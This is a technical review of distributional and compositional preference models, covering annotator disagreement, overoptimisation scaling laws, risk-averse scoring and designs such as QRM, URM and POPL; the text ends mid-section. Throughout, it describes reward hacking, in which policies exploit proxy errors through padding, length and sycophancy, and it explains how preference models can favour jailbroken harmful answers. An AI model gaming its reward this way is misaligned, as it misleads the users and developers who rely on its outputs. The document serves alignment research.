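# Distributional and compositional preference models: do they withstand annotator disagreement, reward hacking and jailbreaks?

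## Preference models and the three ways they fail

A preference model scores an answer to a prompt by how much people would prefer it. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement. They collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of answers, train the preference model to predict those choices, and then train or select a second model, the policy, so that its answers score well. Many papers call the preference model a "reward model", and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the learned score, because a proof or a program either passes or fails. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that general conversation has no such check. Training there therefore still depends on a learned score.

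That score is usually a single number, which can hide disagreement among the people who supplied the choices. A policy optimized hard enough against the score can also raise it without giving better answers. Two families of redesign are meant to fix these problems. Distributional preference models output a spread of possible scores for each answer, while compositional preference models score several named features separately and combine the results.

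### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. To turn many such comparisons into a preference model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, attach an output that produces one number, and adjust the weights until chosen answers tend to outscore rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, makes "tend to" precise. The chance that someone prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

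$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' choices. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score means nothing on its own.

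If 60 of 100 annotators prefer *a*, the formula gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Two different populations could produce this same result. In one, all hundred people find the answers nearly equal, and each would pick *a* six times in ten. In the other, sixty people strongly want *a* and forty strongly want *b*. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Part of the problem is that a binary choice records the direction of a preference but not its strength, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) stresses. The difference matters for what a chatbot should do, because either answer is fine for the indifferent population, while in the divided one a large group gets something it dislikes whichever answer the chatbot gives.

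In practice, the gap often doesn't shrink when annotators disagree, because many developers replace the separate votes with the majority choice before training. A pair that annotators split 60/40 is then recorded as a plain win for *a*. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by training a model on aggregated scores from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people had scored each answer from 1 to 5. The model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

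### Optimising a policy against the score

The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and a larger *n* optimizes more strongly for the score. Reinforcement learning instead updates the weights over many rounds. In each round, the policy writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

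Either way, the optimised policy drifts from the original one. Researchers measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one would rarely give. During reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score to keep the policy close to the original. For best-of-*n*, the standard formula is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Best-of-*n* therefore needs many samples to drift far.

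### Annotators, policies and attackers

Three different parties can make a preference model fail, at three different times.

Annotator disagreement causes problems for preference models while developers are still collecting data. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the split cases. Length was the most common reason for disagreement, contributing to 38% of the sampled cases from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Errors in an answer contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, so more careful annotators would not remove most of the disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell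 (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affected an annotator's choice but is missing from the preference model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instruction they followed. They proved that standard training combines these contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count.

Reward hacking happens later, during optimisation. It means raising the score in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the score was meant to measure. For example, human raters often favour longer answers, so the preference model learns to reward length and the policy fills its answers with repetition and empty phrases. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to the same mechanism. Raters like answers that agree with them, so agreement scores highly even where the user is mistaken.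 Nobody has to intend this, because optimisation favours whatever scores well, including answers that the preference model scores too highly.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes, after release, to make a model give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. The user attacks the policy and may never interact with the preference model, but the preference model can still affect the outcome. It may have rewarded harmful compliance in training, leaving the policy already disposed to comply. The developer may also use it as a filter after release, which protects users only if the preference model scores the harmful answer below the safe one.

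Siththaranjan and colleagues tested for this weakness with a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. A detailed answer to a dangerous request does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. An ordinary preference model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on about a quarter of their jailbreak prompts, a share they call the jailbreak rate. This rate describes how a preference model ranks answers prepared in advance. How often an attacker breaks a finished chatbot also depends on the policy's training, other safeguards and the attacker's persistence.

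In that experiment, a difference in labelling instructions led to a weakness against jailbreaks, so the threats overlap. But a remedy for one threat need not address the others. For example, accurately recording who disagrees with whom does not correct a preference model that overrates an answer every annotator would have disliked.

### Disagreement and ignorance

A preference model's score can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is disagreement between people, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. In the necklace example, some people want the long answer and others the short one, and a thousand more annotators would only measure the split more exactly. Aleatoric uncertainty also includes one person's inconsistency from day to day. The second reason is too little relevant training data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. If the training comparisons contained no answer longer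 than a page, the model's score for a twenty-page answer would be uncertain even if people agreed entirely about that answer. More comparisons of long answers would resolve this uncertainty.

The standard way to detect ignorance is to train several preference models separately, as an ensemble, and see where their predictions differ, because there the data supported more than one view. The variance in the predicted choice can then be split into annotator disagreement and ignorance. Suppose two models each predict a 50% chance that an annotator prefers *a*. The variance of that yes-or-no choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all of it counts as annotator disagreement because the models make the same prediction. If one model instead predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 now comes from the difference between the models, which is ignorance,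 and 0.09 from the uncertainty within each prediction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, gives the general form of this decomposition.

Any single method tends to capture either uncertainty from limited data or disagreement among annotators, but not both. *RewardUQ* adopts the common assumption that each answer has one true score, so the only uncertainty left in the score comes from limited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues drop that assumption and say that their distributional models do not aim to capture uncertainty from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both, using differences within an ensemble of value estimates for uncertainty from limited data and variation among annotators for disagreement. The choice matters because optimisation moves a policy towards unusual answers, where a preference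 model is most likely to lack data. A model could report disagreement perfectly and still give those answers wrong scores with high confidence.

### Overoptimisation

The evidence that this happens goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which set the method for most later work. Measuring the quality of answers at every stage of optimisation would take a vast number of human labels, so the researchers used an existing preference model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth instead. Its output is the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller preference models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, whose output is the proxy score, and tracked both scores throughout.

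The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, levelled off, and then fell. This is overoptimisation. For best-of-*n*, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers and checked its prediction at 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a slightly different curve, *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which also has a peak. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so their gold scores held up for longer. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given *d*. The penalty acted much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues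 warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Random error alone would not usually make the gold score fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores would partly mean choosing answers with high noise. The gold score would then rise by less than the proxy score, but it would still rise. A fall requires errors that are worse among the answers optimisation favours, or noise with a different distribution. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be answers unlike any in the training data, which is a failure of ignorance in the terms above. For example, if longer answers were always better within that data, a proxy may go on rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

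Every later study that uses this set-up inherits its limits. The gold score is itself a model's output, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between what annotators chose and what they wanted. Gao and colleagues also judged their policies too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically and advised caution in extrapolating to stronger ones, a caveat that matters more now than it did in 2022. The basic pattern has held up, though, even in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons with no separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the win rate under these methods, as judged by GPT-4, follows the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning.

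How far one can safely optimise against a proxy depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this relationship using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selection among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score reached grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the square root of the logarithm by only 1.4. The paper gives a theoretical reason for this slow growth. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and in an idealised world where one answer's quality reveals nothing about another's, no method can expect to beat the best of those answers. The allowance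 for drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising past that point risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

### Two redesigns

Distributional preference models predict a spread of scores for each answer, because a single number hides disagreement among annotators. A harmful but detailed answer might get a middling average because some annotators rewarded its helpfulness and others punished its harm. The full spread could show both groups. Developers could then use risk-averse scoring, which ranks answers by a low point of the distribution instead of the mean, and the divisive answer would drop below a safe one that nobody objects to. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who had jailbreaks in mind, hoped this would work even when nobody recorded which annotator followed which instruction. Whether it also helps against reward hacking depends on whether the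 spread widens on unfamiliar answers, which the basic idea doesn't guarantee.

Compositional preference models score a text on several simple features and combine those scores into one. An ordinary preference model has to learn from scratch what makes a text preferable. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) instead prompt a language model to rate features such as readability, informativeness and relevance, and then learn only how much weight to give each one. They hope that fitting a few weights on sensible features will pick up fewer accidental patterns in the data, and so leave fewer flaws for a policy to exploit. A person can also inspect the feature scores to see why an answer did well. However, the language model that scores the features (the judge) can make mistakes of its own, and a policy can exploit those too.

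Five kinds of evidence test these hopes. Proofs show what a method must do if its assumptions hold. Comparisons with repeated human ratings check whether a predicted spread matches how people differ. Tests on fixed pairs of answers, including the jailbreak rate, show how a preference model ranks answers that someone else chose. Training runs that optimise a policy against the model can reveal errors that the policy learns to exploit. In deliberate attacks, a person or program searches for the model's worst errors.

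## How a model predicts a spread of scores

Distributional designs keep most of an ordinary preference model's network and change its last layer, the training loss, or both. The simplest predict a bell curve, which two numbers can describe. The most flexible produce a set of sampled scores whose distribution has no fixed shape. But the more flexible designs usually need ratings of single answers as well as comparisons, and part of the spread they predict can come from the training method instead of the annotators. "Distributionally robust" training is a different technique, despite the similar name. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses it to guard against a shift in the data, by training against the worst data distribution within a set distance of the real one.

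### A mean and a standard deviation

Siththaranjan and colleagues built the simpler of their two models by fine-tuning Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to produce two outputs instead of one. One output is the mean score *μ*. The function ln(1 + *e*^*x*) turns the other into a positive number, the standard deviation *σ*. *μ* and *σ* define a normal distribution, or bell curve, of the scores an answer would get as the hidden context varies, for instance from one annotator to the next.

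The training data are still plain comparisons. For each one, the model predicts the chance that a score drawn at random from *a*'s curve exceeds a score drawn independently from *b*'s. When the annotator chose *a*, the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The prediction depends on the spreads of the two scores as well as the gap between their means, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores. If the means are 0.6 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted share of annotators who prefer the answer with the higher mean is 80%. If one standard deviation is 1.5 instead, the prediction falls to 65%.

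Annotators don't state a spread, so the model has to learn it from the pattern of wins and losses. An answer with a wide spread sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, while an option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Distributional models trained only on comparisons correctly predicted wide spreads for the options above 0.8.

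A bell curve has only one peak, so if half the annotators would score an answer at −1 and the other half at 2, the curve is highest near 0.5, a score nobody would give. This is Wang and colleagues' main objection to normal distributions.

The independent draws cause a problem because in the real data the same annotator judges both answers. Suppose two answers both open with a joke. Annotators who like jokes would score them 10 and 9, and annotators who dislike jokes would score them 2 and 1. Everyone prefers the first answer. But a model that drew independently from the true spread of each answer would pair a 2 for the first with a 9 for the second a quarter of the time, so it would predict a 75% preference for the first answer instead of 100%. Training on such unanimous comparisons pushes the predicted spreads below the true ones. Comparisons with joke-free answers widen them, so the spread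 a model ends up with depends partly on which pairs the developers collected.

### Ranking answers by a low score

Developers can use the spread for risk-averse scoring. For example, a model might score two possible answers to a request for help with a crime (the numbers here are invented). The safe refusal has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, since few annotators feel strongly about it. The harmful answer has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because annotators judging helpfulness scored it high and those judging harm scored it low.

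| Ranking rule | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.60 | harmful |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | −0.20 | 0.00 | harmful |
| Mean minus 0.6 standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.30 | tie |
| 1% quantile (mean minus 2.33 standard deviations) | −1.16 | −2.89 | safe |

The order flips once the penalty exceeds 0.6 standard deviations, which is the gap between the means (0.6) divided by the gap between the standard deviations (1.0). For normal distributions, a penalty that large is equivalent to ranking by a quantile below about the 27th percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the 1% quantile, which is far below that threshold. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.4 standard deviations, which would leave the harmful answer ahead here. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine the zero point or the unit of such scores, but this doesn't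 affect the ranking here, because adding a constant to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves the order unchanged.

Predicting a symmetric curve can make risk-averse scoring penalise an answer that carries little risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the students who need it benefit greatly. If 80% of users would score this information at −0.1 and 20% at 3, the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation 1.24. A normal distribution with those values has a 1% quantile of −2.36, so risk-averse scoring would rank the information below an answer that every user scores at −2. Yet no user scores it below −0.1. The spread comes almost entirely from users who like the answer a lot, but a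 normal distribution is symmetric, so it predicts very low scores as well as very high ones.

Even if the predicted distribution has the right shape, scoring responses by their 1% quantile lets the least satisfied 1% of annotators decide the ranking. That seems reasonable when a user asks for help with a crime, but much less so when they ask whether to choose a gold or a silver necklace.

### Ten bins

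To allow other shapes, Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a categorical model. It has ten outputs, which a standard function (the softmax) converts into probabilities for ten possible scores *u*, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The loss for a comparison that *a* won is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where *w* is 1 if *u*ᵢ is the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. As before, the sum is the chance that a score drawn for *a* beats one drawn independently for *b*. A harmful answer can now have half its probability at 0 and half at 1, with nothing in between.

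The most obvious weakness is coarseness, since two answers that fall in the same bins look identical. This matters most for risk-averse scoring, because a 1% quantile over ten bins can take only ten values, and many answers would tie unless the developers interpolate. The loss also depends only on which score is higher, not by how much. Moving the ten scores closer together or further apart would not change any prediction, so the mean of the distribution depends on a spacing chosen by convention.

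Part of the predicted spread comes from a training bonus rather than from annotators. To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a bonus for spreading probability across the bins, equal to 0.1 times the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how spread out it is). The bonus for a perfectly even distribution is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, compared with a loss of 0.69 for predicting a 50% chance. It applies to every answer, including those on which annotators agree.

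This may help explain why the two models give different results for the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with *r*², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest is the model's estimate of the share due to hidden context. For comparisons that reward only helpfulness, *r*² was 0.89 with normal distributions and 0.63 with bins, which leaves 11% and 37% of the variation for hidden context. When the data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, *r*² fell to 0.53 and 0.41, so both designs detected the added conflict. But the spreads from the two designs are not comparable with each other, and neither is an absolute measure of how much people disagree.

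### Quantiles of feature ratings

Ratings carry more information about the shape of a spread than comparisons, which carry little. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a quantile reward model (QRM) on datasets that rate each answer on features such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The model runs each answer through a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters, then through a set of small linear layers for each feature. Each layer predicts one quantile, such as the rating that 10% of ratings fall below. The layers don't assume that the distribution has a particular shape.

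Each layer trains on a lopsided loss. If *q* is the predicted quantile at level *τ* and *y* is the rating in the data, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when a prediction is one point too high and 0.1 when it is one point too low. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the average loss only while fewer than a tenth of the ratings lie below it, so the best prediction is the one with exactly a tenth of the ratings below it.

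The layers for different quantiles train separately, so their predictions can come out in the wrong order. The predicted 20% quantile of an answer may lie below its 10% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Wang and colleagues list this crossing among the weaknesses of quantile models, along with unstable tails. The tails are unstable because there are few ratings to estimate them from. Only one rating in a hundred lies below a 1% quantile, for example. This is a problem for risk-averse scoring, which relies on the lower tail.

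QRM then combines the features, which makes it partly a compositional model. A second small network, the gating network, reads only the prompt and assigns each feature a weight *g*, with the weights summing to one. It trains on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score, while the quantile layers stay fixed. The combined quantile is the weighted sum of the feature quantiles at the same level:

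$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

Adding quantiles does not mix the distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture and hopes conflicting preferences will appear in it as separate peaks. Suppose every annotator rates a harmful answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two weights are equal. All the helpfulness quantiles are 1 and all the harmlessness quantiles are 0, so every combined quantile is 0.5 and the output has no spread. A true mixture would have half its probability at 0 and half at 1. QRM can thus represent disagreement about how helpful an answer is, but it averages away the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Siththaranjan and colleagues set out to detect.

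For risk-averse scoring, Dorka uses the average of −*e*^(−*λr*) over the predicted scores *r*, which gives low scores extra weight. A larger *λ* means more caution. When the scores follow a normal distribution, this ranks answers by *μ* − *λσ*²/2, so the penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation. In the example above, the safe answer ranks higher once *λ* exceeds 0.6. Unlike the quantile rule, this formula depends on the unit of the scores. If every score doubled, the threshold would fall to 0.3. This isn't a problem for QRM because the rating scales fix its units.

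### A bell curve for each feature

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, also train on feature ratings but return to normal distributions. Their model, URM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, assumes that the features vary independently, and combines the feature scores with either preset or learned weights. Its measure of disagreement about an answer is the sum of the variances. URM's distributions are less flexible in shape than QRM's, and the model is relevant to the study of distributional models mostly because its two training losses have opposite effects on the spread.

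One is the standard likelihood loss. Leaving out a constant, the loss for a rating *R* is

$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

A larger *σ* reduces the penalty for a rating far from the mean but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when *σ* matches the typical distance between the ratings and the mean, as a standard deviation should.

The other loss draws a random score from the predicted distribution and squares its distance from the rating. Averaged over the random draws, this comes to

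$$(R-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

Here the spread can only add to the loss, so the best value of *σ* is zero regardless of what the annotators did. Training therefore steadily shrinks the quantity that the model is supposed to estimate.

Lou and colleagues compared both versions on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a preference model scores the better of two fixed answers higher. The squared-distance version reached 92.9%, a version with no spread 92.0%, and the likelihood version 91.7%. The order was the same when they started from a different base model. They credit the best result to modelling preferences as distributions. Given the loss, a likelier explanation is that random noise during training made the means more robust. Either way, the likelihood version, which actually fits a spread, did slightly worse than the version without one, so a distributional model's accuracy on such a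 benchmark is weak evidence of whether its spread is right.

### Sampling scores without a fixed shape

The diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues makes no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution. It borrows its method from image generators, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, but it produces a score, or a list of scores for up to 19 features. A frozen language model with 7.5 billion parameters summarises the prompt and answer as a vector **h**. A much smaller network, with about 12 million parameters, then uses **h** to turn noise into scores.

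During training, the developers take a real rating and mix it with random noise:

$$\text{noisy rating}=\sqrt{k}\times\text{rating}+\sqrt{1-k}\times\text{noise}$$

The number *k* falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the noisy rating is mostly rating at early steps and mostly noise at late ones. The small network takes the noisy rating, the step and **h** as input and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, computed only over the features that somebody rated.

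To score a new answer, the model runs the procedure in reverse. It starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise in each of ten steps to produce one sampled score. Wang and colleagues draw 32 samples per answer and compute their mean, standard deviation or a quantile. If similar answers in the training data received either very high or very low ratings, some samples are high and others low, even though no one specified a distribution with two peaks in advance.

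The same design can train on comparisons alone, but the spread then means something else. Diffusion needs a target score, which comparisons don't supply, so Wang and colleagues assign 0.5 to every chosen answer and −0.5 to every rejected one. They add a Bradley–Terry loss to keep chosen answers scored above rejected ones. The noise-prediction loss fits these two values, so an answer that might plausibly win or lose its comparison will tend to show two peaks, whether or not annotators fall into two camps.

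Sampling also introduces settings that change the output. To strengthen the influence of the answer's text, the method takes the difference between the noise predicted with **h** and without it, and multiplies that difference by a guidance factor. With a factor of 1, the samples follow the distribution that training fitted. Wang and colleagues use 7. On RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a preference model to find the best of four answers, the multi-feature model scored 57.6% with a factor of 1, 65.6% with 7, and 57.6% again with 14. More denoising steps normally make sampling more exact, yet going from 10 steps to 100 cut the score to 49.4%. The settings that rank answers best therefore differ from those that should reproduce the learned distribution most faithfully. This weakens the case for treating the samples as representative of human opinion, even though their distribution can take many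 shapes.

Scoring an answer takes about 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for an ordinary preference model with the same encoder. The ten steps account for nearly all the extra time. Drawing more samples adds little time because the hardware processes them in parallel.

### Spread on unfamiliar answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues set out to model only disagreement, so their loss widens the spread where annotators' choices conflict. Nothing in the loss widens it for answers unlike those in the training data. Suppose a policy learns to produce long, repetitive answers because the preference model overrates them, and the model gives one such answer a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The answer's 1% quantile is 2.30, far above those of both answers in the table, so risk-averse scoring would choose it even if every annotator would hate it.

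QRM has the same gap, since Dorka limits it to disagreement. A single URM and the diffusion model also learn their spreads from variation in the labels, which isn't pure disagreement either. If developers merge several people's ratings into one before training, the differences between those people are lost from the data. The remaining variation is the part of the merged rating that the network can't predict from its features, and a better network would shrink it even if no rater changed their opinion.

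To account for a model's ignorance, Lou and colleagues train an ensemble of three URMs, which they call URME. Their first uncertainty measure is the largest difference between any two members' scores for an answer, which should be greater for unfamiliar answers. The second is the largest variance that any single member predicts. They say the second measure captures both kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't compare the members' predictions, so it would not flag an answer for which all three predict the same narrow, mistaken spread. They propose discarding or penalising answers for which either measure is high.

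How well an ensemble detects errors depends on how different its members are. The three URMs start from the same pretrained preference model and learn from the same dataset. They differ in their random seeds, the starting weights of the output layer, and the order and grouping of the training examples. If the pretrained model already makes a mistake, such as favoring longer responses, all three are likely to inherit it. Their scores would then stay close together exactly where a policy does the most damage. Members with more varied origins would help, but they would cost more.

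### Keeping track of who holds which view

Each spread so far describes the scores for a single answer. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that this loses the link between one annotator's views on different answers. For example, half of a group of people might score outcomes A, B and C as 1, 1 and 0, while the other half score them 0, 0 and 1. Each outcome then has the same spread, with half the scores at 0 and half at 1. But a plan that delivers A and then B gives the first half 2 points and the second half nothing, while a plan that delivers B and then C gives each half 1 point. Someone who knows only the three spreads can't tell the unfair plan from the fair one.

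Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues concede that this doesn't matter when a chatbot gives a single answer, because the risk of that answer depends only on its own distribution. That holds if the distribution is correct, but as the two joke answers showed, a model that learns spreads from comparisons already loses information by ignoring that one person judged both answers. It also doesn't hold for long conversations or tasks with many steps, where the same group could lose out every time.

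Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) replaces the spread with a set of functions, each of which scores every possible answer. For each group of annotators, the set is meant to include a function that matches the group's views, even though nobody recorded who belongs to which group. A function is "Pareto optimal" if no other function does at least as well on every comparison and better on some.

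POPL finds these functions by lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing. In the chatbot experiment, it starts with 1,000 random candidates for the last layer of an existing preference model and puts the training comparisons in random order. It discards every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then every remaining candidate that gets the second wrong, and so on. If all the remaining candidates get a comparison wrong, POPL assumes that the comparison contradicts an earlier one and skips it. It stops when one candidate is left, or picks one of the remaining candidates at random if the comparisons run out first. It repeats this selection with a new random order each time until it has 1,000 candidates again. It then makes small random changes to their weights to produce the next generation, and runs the whole cycle 100 times.

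The random order preserves minority views. Suppose one annotator preferred a detailed harmful answer to a refusal and another preferred the refusal. No function can fit both comparisons, so in each round the procedure keeps functions that fit whichever comes earlier and skips the other. Over many rounds it produces some functions that favour the detailed answer and some that favour the refusal, whereas ordinary training would produce a compromise.

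For risk-averse scoring, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues take 100 functions from the last generation, score an answer with each, and use the 10th percentile. They first subtract each function's median score on the training answers, which gives the functions a common zero point but not a common unit. Selection depends only on whether a function orders answers correctly, so scaling up a function's weights doesn't affect its selection, but it makes its scores more extreme and gives it more influence on the low percentile.

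The method changes only the last layer, so it takes under an hour on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. It searches by random variation instead of following the gradient of a loss, which its developers list as a limitation. A mislabelled comparison early in the order can also eliminate every candidate that ranks the pair correctly.

The spread of scores across POPL's functions combines disagreement between groups with uncertainty about unfamiliar answers. Functions that suit different groups will differ on divisive answers, and they may also differ on unfamiliar ones because the training comparisons may not constrain those scores. POPL resembles an ensemble in this respect. As in an ensemble, all the functions can make the same error, but the problem is worse in POPL because they all use the same features from one frozen network. If those features make a bad answer look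 like a good one, all the functions can overrate it.

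## How a model scores features and combines them

The features that POPL's functions share have no labels, whereas compositional preference models usually start from features a person can name. The rule for combining these named features matters most when an answer is excellent in one respect and unacceptable in another.

### Fourteen features and fourteen weights

Go and colleagues chose 13 features, including helpfulness, factual accuracy, readability, relevance and sufficient detail. For each feature, they gave a language model the conversation and asked it to reply with only a number from 1 to 10. The prompt for accuracy, for example, defines 1 as "egregiously incorrect" and 10 as "fully correct". 10 is always the best score, so a 10 on the feature named "biased" means that the answer isn't biased at all. The fourteenth feature is the answer's length, which doesn't need a language model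 to score it. They tried both GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as the judge.

The raw scores aren't comparable across features. A judge might give nearly every answer an 8 or 9 for readability but use the whole scale for accuracy. Go and colleagues therefore standardise each feature, which means subtracting its average over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation better than average. They then fit one weight *w* per feature to human comparisons, using logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' scores:

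$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_c w_c\,(r_c(a)-r_c(b))}}$$

Here *r*_c(*a*) is the standardised score of answer *a* on feature *c*. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that an answer's overall score must be a weighted sum of its feature scores. Training an ordinary preference model adjusts billions of parameters, whereas here the human comparisons determine only 14 weights. A penalty on large weights shrinks the weights of features that add little to the prediction.

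Weights can be negative, and a negative weight can reverse the verdict, as in this invented example with three features:

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Detail | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Readability | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | | −0.30 |

The model gives A a 43% chance of winning. Without the readability feature, A would lead by 0.10 and have a 52% chance. With a readability weight of +0.2, A would lead by 0.50 and have a 62% chance.

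Go and colleagues' fitted weight for readability was −0.120 with Flan-T5 as the judge and +0.184 with GPT-3.5, although few people prefer text that is hard to read. The negative weight probably arises because most of the features rise and fall together. The Flan-T5 version also has a feature for being easy to understand, with a weight of +0.124, so an answer that is one standard deviation better on both features gains only 0.004. When two features measure nearly the same thing, the regression can split the weight between them in many ways without changing its predictions much, so a single weight is weak evidence of what people want. The split does matter when a policy is optimised against the model, because the policy could raise its score by writing text that the judge rates as easy to understand but hard to read.

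### Weights that change with the prompt

Safety should dominate the score when a user asks for something dangerous, but it hardly matters for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, therefore let each feature's weight depend on the prompt. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Rather than prompt a judge for these ratings, they add a linear layer to an existing preference model with 8 billion parameters and fit that layer to ratings from eight datasets, keeping the rest of the network frozen.

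A gating network like the one in Dorka's QRM then weights the ratings according to the prompt. Its weights can't be negative, which creates a difficulty with length, because most of the ratings rise with verbosity and no combination of positive weights can cancel that. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from every other rating before combining them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

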